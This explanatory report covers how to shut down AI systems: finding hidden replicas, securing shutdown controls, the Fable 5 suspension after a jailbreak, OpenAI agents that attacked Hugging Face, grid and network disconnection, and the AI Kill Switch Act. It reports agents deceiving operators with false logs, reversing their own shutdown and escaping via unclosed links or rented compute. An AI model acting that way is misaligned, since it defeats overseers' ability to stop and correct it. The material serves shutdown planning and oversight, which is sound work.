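Power readings could also help. A busy server with eight high-end accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the four test servers might be using 40 kilowatts in a rack that should be almost idle. A meter for the whole building might not reveal this, because cooling, storage and network equipment would still draw power. An idle replica would be even harder to spot because it would use less electricity.

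Staff should match individual serial numbers as well as totals, because an inventory that lists one server twice and omits another would still have the correct total. DMTF's April 2026 release advises manufacturers not to split one system into several server records, which should make such mistakes less likely. Fields giving each accelerator's position in the rack, like those in Google's code, could help staff find the physical machine.

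These checks would be less useful if the missing replica were on rented servers in another building, because the local meters and management network would not detect it. The key log or a cloud bill might reveal it.

### Protecting the controls

Anyone who can turn off 280 servers in an emergency can also do so by mistake. An intruder who gained control of the shutdown system could cause an outage or prevent staff from stopping the model. The controllers can also have security flaws. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) described three in the management controller for AMD's MI300X accelerators, one rated high severity. Possible effects included loss of service and corrupted data.

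The usual protections start with a separate management network that the servers' ordinary workloads cannot reach. Staff need individual accounts with strong authentication and permission to operate only the equipment they are responsible for. They also have to keep controller firmware up to date and send logs to a system that the same administrators cannot alter. DMTF (2025) has released an SPDM Authorization Specification, which could help devices check who may give them commands, but manufacturers still have to support it.

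An AI agent that helps manage a data centre might reverse its own shutdown if it has permission to switch servers on. DMTF's list of open-source tools includes one that lets agents control equipment through Redfish using ordinary language, which could make maintenance easier. Operators should deny agents control over the power, network ports and key server that their shutdown depends on.

Approval rules can depend on how much is being shut down. One staff member might be allowed to suspend a session immediately, while powering off a whole site might require two people. The second approval would reduce the risk of an accidental outage but take time. For urgent cases, the company could let one person block new requests and revoke credentials while a colleague reviews the order to cut power.

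The control system also needs to keep working during the shutdown. If it runs on the cluster it is turning off, it may stop before it has sent all the commands. Staff could lose access if their login service is on the same machines. Operators can avoid both problems by running the controls elsewhere and keeping emergency credentials offline.

TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure response time and check that credentials no longer work. In a mixed cluster, staff could test a few servers from each chip family, including one that has lost contact with the scheduler. They could also start a harmless replica outside the scheduler, without telling the team running the drill, to see whether the team finds it.

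## Case reports: models and agents that have been shut down

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier, after the US Commerce Department restricted them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

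The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak on 11 June, the day before the government acted.

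### What the Commerce Department ordered

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time requiring it to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers and left its other models available.

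*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a letter that Bloomberg saw. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Formally, he imposed a licence requirement under export-control law and did not order anyone to switch off a machine.

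The order was almost certainly in writing, although Anthropic received the evidence for the jailbreak only verbally. Reuters also saw a copy of the order, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Axios attributed the letter to the White House, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Press reports say the letter arrived just after 5 p.m. or at about 5:30 p.m., which roughly matches the more exact time Anthropic gave.

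The two sides disagree much more about the conversations before the letter. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An official told the same outlet that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its newest model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that the effort lasted around 24 hours. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, maintains that Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic says that officials never genuinely asked for its cooperation, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Both versions could be partly right if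 the officials were counting from Jassy's report and Anthropic from the first explicit deadline.

### Why a limit on foreign nationals stopped everyone

Anthropic could have applied a ban on particular countries more easily because, according to Axios, it was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. But under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. An account may show a billing address and the location of an internet connection, but both could be identical for a Canadian and an American in the same Chicago office.

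An operator can use a serving-layer switch selectively only if it knows which users to cut off. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Anthropic knew who that customer was, but it did not know which of its other users were foreign, so it could comply only by cutting all of them off.

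A narrower order covering only the model's weights might have had little effect on the public because, as Rozenshtein points out, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model over the internet. But it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have included some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The broad shutdown also cut off people who were using the models to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews.

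### Closing every route to the models

The Next Web (2026) lists four Anthropic products as affected: Claude.ai, the Claude API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Amazon's customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Anthropic could presumably cut off access through Claude Platform on its own, but it had to ask Amazon to cut off access through Bedrock. In a notice copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

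Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry must also have withdrawn Fable 5, since Anthropic later promised to re-enable it on both. Anthropic does not give times for either platform.

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products also had to respond. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that Notion, which makes note and document software, disabled the model and switched customers' custom agents to another Claude model, Opus 4.8. The web-hosting company Netlify reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

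The table lists these notices in chronological order, along with Anthropic's own, which is preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's and Pulsetic's times are assumed to be in UTC, as Pingoru's are. The 10 p.m. entry comes from the press reports.

| Eastern Time | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | – |
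| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts notice of the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon reports Anthropic's request to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 hours 43 minutes |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify reports failing requests | 11 hours 4 minutes |

Anthropic therefore took less than five hours to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The technical work probably took less time, because staff also had to read the letter and decide how to comply. The last two entries show when companies told their customers, and Netlify's requests had probably been failing for hours before it posted its notice.

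Getting Anthropic to act also took hours, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. Anthropic says four hours and 21 minutes passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, nearly as long as the withdrawal took. The government says its officials spent most of a day trying to persuade the company.

Chips played little part in this case. The list of chips that Anthropic gave in April predates Fable 5, so it does not establish which of them served the new models. The make of chip should not have mattered with a serving-layer switch. Anthropic's dependence on other companies was a bigger complication, because a cloud platform that was slow to act would have left one route to the models open.

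### Restoring access

Restoring the models took much longer than shutting them down. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He listed the institutions in an annex to his letter and also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. This rule suited a serving-layer switch much better than the first rule had, because Anthropic only needed to recognise the listed organisations.

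The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own products the next day and promised that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow as quickly as possible. Customers had been without the model for 18 or 19 days.

Anthropic spent part of that time training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that it stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The restart took only about a day once the government gave permission, so most of the delay came from this fix and the negotiations.

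Netlify's status page marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Anthropic restored Fable 5, so operators should not rely on status pages alone to tell when a model is available again.

### Replicas that may have kept running

Netlify's failed requests are good evidence that outside customers had lost access, but they are not evidence of what happened to the replicas. Lutnick's order restricted who could use the models. Under the order's reported wording, Anthropic could comply without clearing the weights from any accelerator, and its American staff could keep using both models.

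Some replicas probably kept running. During the suspension, Anthropic tested its new classifier against the reported jailbreak, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, which would have been hard to do without running Fable 5 somewhere. This is not a criticism of Anthropic, since an export order does not require chips to be idle. But if a model were out of control, the authorities would need records from the scheduler, the key server and the power meters to conclude that it had stopped.

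The circumstances also favoured a successful shutdown. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it, its staff still controlled their own systems, and the model did not interfere. The company had a lot to lose by refusing, because it had been threatened with penalties and was preparing a stock-market listing. A developer outside the reach of US law might have ignored the letter, and one whose administrators had lost access to their accounts might have been unable to comply. The case supports only the narrower conclusion that a willing developer in control of its systems can withdraw a closed model within hours through the serving layer.

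### OpenAI's agents and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI lost far more time in July 2026 because it did not realise that its agents needed stopping. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account, and Fortune covered the findings that August.

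The company therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to identify the agents as its own. Even if a kill switch had worked instantly on 20 July, the attack would already have been over for a week. In the Fable 5 case, the government heard about the jailbreak two days after the release and took roughly another day to issue its order. Anthropic then stopped the system in less than five hours. In both cases, stopping the system accounted for a small part of the total delay.

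OpenAI's new procedure is meant to shorten the first part. A monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. After an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

If that is right, the 30-minute rule would have stopped the agents with more than 23 hours to spare. If the monitor had missed them, the rule would have made no difference, because the 30 minutes start only when the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI was also judging in hindsight, and the next attack may look different. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which have patches so far.

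Responders also have to pause the right agents. METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 700 agents had taken part, so pausing only the agent that triggered an alert could have left hundreds running. A rule that pauses a whole group of agents would be safer, but each false alarm would interrupt more legitimate work.

Like an expiring licence, the procedure makes a pause the default, but it still relies on people. OpenAI's agents would presumably keep running if the responders missed the alert or could not reach the controls. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove this weakness. But staff could no longer catch a false alarm before the shutdown, so OpenAI would need to be much more confident in its monitor.

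### Open-weight copies without a common operator

Anthropic and OpenAI could give orders to the people running their systems, but an open-weight model has no common operator once people have downloaded it. If Lutnick had sent his letter to the publisher of such a model, the publisher could have deleted the files from its website and closed any service it ran. Cloud companies hosting the model could also have withdrawn it, as Amazon did with Fable 5. But everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have had a complete copy. The publisher controls no accounts or decryption keys on those people's machines and usually doesn't know where they are.

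Free software also lets people run copies of open-weight models on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. The largest models need several accelerators or a server with a lot of memory, while small or compressed ones fit on a good laptop. Someone whose accelerator had a chip-level switch could therefore move the model files to a machine without one. To disable every copy, governments would need a switch in consumer devices as well as data-centre chips, including those that people already own.

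Withdrawing a closed model has a similar limit, because the developer cannot take back what the model has already produced. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, or train another model on its answers. The claim has a single source, and Anthropic says that officials never raised the issue. If anyone did collect enough answers before access was cut off on the evening of 12 June, they could still have used them for training.

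The effect of withdrawing a model therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anthropic found no lag for the behaviour that prompted the June order. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. This is weak evidence about harder attacks, because the task was fairly easy and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

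Broader tests still show a gap. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its Intelligence Index. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model that month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The difference of about 12 points does not convert directly into a lag in months. CEPA predicted that Chinese systems, many of them with fewer guardrails, would probably match Fable 5 within months of its suspension.

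If that forecast is roughly right, withdrawing a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by months at most. The delay could still be useful, for example if software companies used it to fix the flaws the model can find. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, nobody can withdraw it in the same way. Hoefer considers this a serious argument for restricting a sensitive capability early, since waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. To be able to stop such a model, a government would have to act before the developer publishes the weights.

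## Power and network disconnection: what outages and legal analysis show

Every AI model needs electricity, including one that no company can withdraw. Cutting a data centre off from the grid may therefore be the simplest hardware-independent switch, although large data centres can usually run for hours or days without grid power.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine how US authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They conclude that officials could not do this quickly within the law, and call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". The paper is mainly a legal and institutional analysis, but records of real outages support much of its account of backup power.

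Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani and colleagues. The definition covers situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues exclude misuse and ordinary breakdowns because officials can order an owner to act in those cases.

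### Six rungs, with the grid last

The white paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting off the power grid comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
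| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials miss a connection or lack clear legal powers |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent is using computers abroad |

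The first four rungs mostly use controls that developers and data centres already have. The last two also involve companies that do not help run the model and may know nothing about it.

Officials would need the last-resort option if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, or if the system was using the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. They might also need it if people took too long to agree that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues think these failures could easily happen together, because a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

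Their main example is a moderately dangerous agent, because they expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. In the example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model and fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, whose operator rents space and power to many companies. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

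Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees, and it gives the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The building's operator could probably stop this agent by switching off the firm's racks. Cutting off the whole building is useful only if the operator refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order against the operator would take too long.

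### What electricity law allows

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the agent is difficult partly because many smaller and less visible sites could run it, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A replica on 50 accelerators would need about seven servers, each drawing 10 kilowatts. The total of 70 kilowatts would hardly stand out on a large building's electricity bill.

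Once officials had an address, they would need someone with the authority to cut its power. In the US, states regulate retail rates and approve infrastructure, while the federal government regulates wholesale rates and connections to the transmission network (Wiseman and McHale, 2026). Utilities are also obliged to serve their customers. They can normally disconnect someone who does not pay or whose equipment endangers the network, but neither reason would apply if an agent hacked a hospital from a building with safe wiring and no unpaid bills.

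According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), electricity rules do not provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site. They also do not account for an emergency in which activity inside a computing facility affects people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but a rogue AI agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

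A utility might agree to cut the power without an order and defend itself in court later. But it would have to weigh a possible lawsuit against a danger it could not judge, so officials could not count on its help.

Texas probably has the closest thing to an existing switch. Senate Bill 6 was passed in 2025 to protect the grid as data centres and other large users increase demand. It covers sites that use at least 75 megawatts. For those that connect after 2025, utilities must have arrangements and any necessary equipment in place to reduce the site's load when a shortage forces controlled blackouts. That equipment could be a breaker that the utility opens remotely. However, the law provides for its use in a grid emergency, not in response to what a customer's computers are doing.

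Using the law might not stop a model, because it also lets ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, direct large sites to switch to backup generators in an emergency, and servers on backup power keep working. The law would not cover a small site with only a few replicas, since one 70-kilowatt replica uses about a thousandth of the 75-megawatt threshold.

A federal emergency order similarly gave officials a way to move data centres off the grid during a shortage, but not to turn them off. The US Department of Energy issued the order on 30 June 2026, allowing major facilities, including data centres, to use backup generation across 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. According to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026), the order was a last resort to relieve the grid and did not apply to critical services such as air traffic control and water treatment.

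### How data centres respond to losing the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where Loudoun County alone has more than 250 data centres, has had at least four such events since 2024.

| Date | Load moved to backup power | Cause | Time on backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Repeated faults on a transmission line | Hours, for about 1,260 MW |
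| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 MW | No cause given | No figure given |
| June 2025 | One Microsoft site | Substation failure | Seven days |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Mechanical failure on a transmission line | No figure given |

The July 2026 event was the largest of its kind in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. The grid's protective equipment cleared the fault properly, but data centres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected anyway. The sudden drop in demand caused high voltage, and a second group of data centres then disconnected. The loss was nearly 4% of the electricity PJM was supplying at the time.

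The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, investigated the 2024 event. Its *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes six voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Some data centres count such disturbances, switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until staff manually reconnect them to the grid. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at the third drop, 16 seconds after the first. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, 60 data centres disconnected at once.

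Those data centres' own protection systems, not utility equipment, disconnected them after voltage drops too short for a person to notice. A deliberate grid cut would probably trigger the same systems. Such disconnections can have serious consequences for the grid, but a data centre's own event log does not record those consequences as a problem (Power Magazine, 2026).

### Batteries, generators and fuel

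When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply takes over immediately, usually running on batteries. According to NERC, central units typically support two to five megawatts, and smaller units in individual racks support three or four kilowatts. The batteries only need to last until backup generators start, normally a few minutes at most. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps the power on until a diesel engine takes over.

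After that, the limit is fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' worth on site. A site that can get deliveries may last much longer. CBS News' *Virginia fines a Microsoft data center for emissions violations* (2026) reports that Microsoft's site in Leesburg had to run 62 emergency engines over seven days after its substation failed in June 2025. The site's emissions limits did not stop the engines at the time, though Virginia fined the data centre nearly $2.5 million the following year for exceeding them.

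A 30-megawatt site with enough diesel for 48 hours at full load could keep a model running for that long after officials cut the grid connection, even if they turned back every fuel tanker. At roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, the site's generators would burn about 180,000 litres a day, or six large tanker loads. If whoever controlled the site switched off nine-tenths of its load but kept the model's servers on, the fuel could last about 20 days.

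Backup equipment at AI sites may be less reliable than these figures suggest. Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* that rapid swings in electricity use are causing batteries and generators to malfunction or wear out early. The strain is greatest during training, when hundreds of thousands of GPUs can speed up and slow down together, so a site that only runs finished models probably has fewer problems. Officials could not reasonably base an emergency plan on a generator failing.

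Some sites may not depend on the grid at all. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines for new data centres. One of Malik's sources also described gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis, where Anthropic rents computing power. A turbine supplied by a pipeline doesn't rely on stored fuel that would run out, so to stop it from outside, officials would also have to cut off the gas. That would involve another company and another set of rules.

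Regulators are changing the rules for data centres to keep the grid reliable, rather than to make AI systems easier to shut down. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable reliability standards for data centres and other large computing sites. NERC has to submit the first part by the end of 2026, and PJM expects requirements in 2027 for staying connected through brief disturbances. These rules should make mass disconnections less common, but data centres will still have generators for longer outages. If the rules led NERC to register large data centres, officials would at least have a better list of where they are.

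### Cutting the network connections

If an agent loses its network connection, backup generators may keep its chips computing, but it cannot break into another hospital or copy itself to another building. Investigators could also examine the machines' memory, which a power cut would erase.

A data centre's operator can isolate a server fairly easily, but if it does not cooperate, officials have to go to the companies that connect the building to the outside world. A large data centre usually has several internet carriers, with cables entering at different points so that damage to one does not take the building offline. Some tenants have private links to cloud companies or their own offices. Networks may also exchange traffic directly at an internet exchange.

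Colgan and colleagues warn that blocking every path would require reaching many private parties, and that missing even one would be a problem. They describe the legal powers to compel these companies as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

Suppose a building has ten outside connections, and officials have a 95% chance of closing each one in time. If those chances are independent, they have only about a 60% chance of closing all ten. One open connection may be enough for the agent to escape. Copying one terabyte of model weights would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link and 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. A mobile connection would be much slower, but the agent could still use it to send instructions to a copy running elsewhere.

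Closing the connections one at a time could also warn the agent. It would be safer for all the carriers to act at once, but that would require a list of the connections and an agreed procedure, both prepared in advance. The list would have to include the tenants' private links, which the building's operator may not know about in detail.

### Harm to hospitals, utilities and other tenants

Cutting grid power affects everyone in the building. At first it may do little harm to other tenants, but it also does not stop the agent, because all the machines switch to backup power. When the fuel runs out, the agent stops and the other tenants face serious disruption. If a hospital keeps patient records in the building, or a utility runs important software there, officials need to arrange to move them before then. Disconnecting the whole building from the network would cut these tenants off immediately.

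Moving other tenants elsewhere may be difficult. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that data centres need spare computing capacity to maintain service after a disruption, but demand for AI computing exceeds supply. It also warns that grid instability and attacks on AI data centres could cause failures in other critical infrastructure. A deliberate shutdown could have some of the same effects, although officials could warn the other tenants beforehand.

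Smaller companies may suffer most among the model's lawful users. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* expected them to be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. This is a reason to switch off only the dangerous agent's machines where possible, but a utility outside the building cannot do that.

The electricity grid could probably cope with the loss of one site. In July 2026, PJM lost about four times the load of a one-gigawatt data centre and brought supply and demand back within its required limits in nine minutes. A smaller grid might struggle more, and so might PJM if officials disconnected many sites at once. The sites would also have to return gradually, because NERC warns that reconnecting large amounts of load can be difficult for grid operators.

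### When the system can restart elsewhere

Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can restart elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

This makes the example rather narrow. The agent can deceive its operator for weeks and break into hundreds of organisations, but it has not copied itself to another site. This is possible because a frontier model's weights are large and need suitable accelerators, and an agent may be able to use a model without access to its files. However, an agent with stolen credentials and a steady income could probably rent computing power under another name. The longer it went unnoticed, the less likely it would be that cutting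 off one building would stop it.

Vermeer, of RAND, considered the extreme case of a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. *How to kill a rogue AI*, an article about this research, explains why shutting down the internet would be difficult. It would be hard to disable all the servers that computers use to find websites before the AI responded. Destroying the undersea cables that carry 97% of the world's internet traffic would not be feasible, because there are too many cables and alternative routes.

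Vermeer therefore puts more weight on prevention and on planning before a crisis, because he expects unilateral action at short notice to be risky and probably insufficient. Colgan and colleagues find a similar gap in current US policy proposals, which focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

Some of that planning could be fairly simple for a single building. Officials and the building's operator could list its network connections, generators, fuel supplies and most vulnerable tenants, and agree on whom to call at night. They could also choose someone inside the building to operate its emergency power-off, since a utility can cut only the grid connection.

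## Legal texts: who may order a shutdown

A data centre's operator can use its emergency power-off at any time, but officials need legal authority to require the operator to do so. Congress has not passed a law giving officials that authority over AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models. Several bills would replace this approach with a more deliberate process, but they differ over who decides, what must happen first, what must stop and how a company can object. Authorities in the European Union and China can already take some AI services off the market, although the chips behind those services may keep running.

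### Which models the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The most detailed proposal is Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. His office published a text dated 13 July 2026, ten days before he introduced the bill, and later press accounts give the same thresholds and penalties.

A model is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. To be a "covered entity", a company must operate such a model, or a system that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in combined gross revenue from the model in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

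The first test is set in dollars, so it applies to any make of chip, but the amount of computing needed to meet it rises as prices fall. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for about 104 days. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and the model would fall below the threshold. The draft does not specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price.

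The revenue test covers the preceding year, so a company that offered its first large model in January 2027 could not qualify before January 2028, however dangerous the model was. But once a developer qualifies through an older model, the duties seem to extend to any other covered technology it has. It is less clear whether that includes unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of computing.

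The Secretary of Homeland Security could fix some of these problems. The bill requires the secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account the cost to small businesses, the models' capabilities and how developers make the weights available. The last factor might eventually lead the secretary to include some open-weight models, which Lieu has said the bill as written would not affect.

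### What a company must be able to stop

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. A company might reasonably conclude that it has complied when no replica is answering requests, even if the weights are still in the accelerators' memory.

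The sponsors' summary, also from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists throttling among the required abilities, but the draft requires the secretary only to consider a graduated system. Such a system could include slowing inference, reducing the model's share of computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether these measures might disrupt critical infrastructure.

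If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the rules would be due by 31 March 2027, but the government's voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would not be due until 29 June. Companies might therefore have to build their switches before seeing the standards.

### When Homeland Security could give the order

The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order. The company would then carry it out. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would not get direct access to a developer's servers.

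An emergency order is possible only once a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
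- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad, since an agent that deletes files against instructions could arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The main limit on the secretary would be that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

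All four definitions exclude anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults) or "other structured testing". The exclusion matters because the sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the Fable 5 suspension, and the emergency power probably wouldn't have applied to either.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began during OpenAI's internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they reached another company's systems. OpenAI could respond that the evaluation was still structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. Both arguments are plausible, and it would be better to settle them before an emergency.

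The Fable 5 case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, which did what they asked and concealed nothing. Officials worried about what other users might do with it. The bill would require Anthropic to be able to suspend an account that posed a risk of breaking the law, but a risk of misuse alone is not a covered incident. If Congress wants the new power to replace the export-control method, it will probably need to add a trigger that covers dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them.

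### Appeals, checks and fines

Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration, but the model must stay off while it waits. If the company uses all 48 hours, the secretary has until 8 March to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., until 30 April, because the 60-day limit runs from the order and not from the secretary's answer. Nothing in the bill suspends the order during a court petition either, though the company could presumably ask the judges for a temporary stay.

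The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for restarting the model. A company that had repaired the fault would therefore need the secretary to withdraw the order or the court to overturn it.

The provisions on proof are stronger. As soon as practicable, the company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and operators where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic work. An inspector could ask for the scheduler records and power readings that would reveal a forgotten replica. The draft sets no time limit for the shutdown, so the secretary would have to put a deadline in each order.

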